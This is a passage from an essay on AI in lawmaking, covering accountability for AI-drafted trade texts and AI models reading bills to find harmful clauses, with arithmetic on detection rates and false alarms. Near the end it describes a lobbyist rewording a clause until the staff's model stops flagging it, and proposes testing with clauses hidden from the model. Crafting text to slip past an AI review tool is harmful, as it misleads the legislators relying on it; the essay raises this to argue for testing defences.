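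Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs a technology consultancy, told McQue that nobody can hold AI to account because it can't explain its choice of words. But legislators don't need to hold the AI to account if they can question the person who submitted the text. The US Trade Representative would still have to appear before the committees and say why the government had accepted a clause. He might know less about why an alternative had been rejected, since some human negotiators would remember arguing over it, while an AI drafter would have had no such argument. Dismissing him would also change less than it does now if his successor kept using the same model.

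AI drafting doesn't change who can repeal a law or amend a treaty. But if AI makes texts longer, members may take longer to find provisions they want to change.

### AI as a reader

Many legislatures already approve texts that almost nobody has read, so an imperfect AI reader could still be a large improvement. Sanders and Schneier note that AI can explain how a bill affects a given district, or notice that an insurance bill omits one disaster from its list in a single place. The US House clerk's office began using AI in 2024 to help show how new bills relate to existing law. If Marjorie Taylor Greene's staff had asked a good AI model which sections of the 2025 budget bill limited the powers of the states, it would very probably have found the clause on state AI laws.

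If an ordinary reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a harmful clause, as assumed earlier, an AI model with a 70 per cent chance is about as likely to notice it as 24 independent human readers together. But if 100 members all ask the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance that anyone notices the clause is still 70 per cent. Three models that made unrelated mistakes would find it 97 per cent of the time, so a legislature would gain a lot by using several models from different suppliers.

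False alarms would reduce that gain. Suppose a bill has 1,000 clauses, ten of them harmful, and a model finds nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would have about 59 clauses to check, 50 of them harmless. At ten minutes each, that is about ten hours' work, which several aides could share overnight, compared with nearly 170 hours for the whole bill.

A summary is less useful than a search of this kind, because whoever writes it has to guess what the reader cares about. Jeantet and Savarese cite 2023 research by the technology company Vectara, which found that chatbots added false information to about 3 per cent of summaries in the best case and 27 per cent in one of the worst. Models have improved greatly since then, so those figures are out of date. They also cover only false additions, and omissions are a greater risk for a legislator looking for a hidden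 clause.

A lobbyist who knew which model congressional staff used could also keep rewording a clause until the model stopped flagging it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, suggested to McQue that researchers ask trained people and AI models to find errors in the same draft bills and compare the results. Those drafts should include clauses that someone has tried to hide from the model.

Members also need to be able to act on what the AI finds. Under fast track, they would have to run it on the draft text before the agreement is signed, or at the latest before the mock markup. A senator who learned of a bad clause on the day of the vote could not change it.
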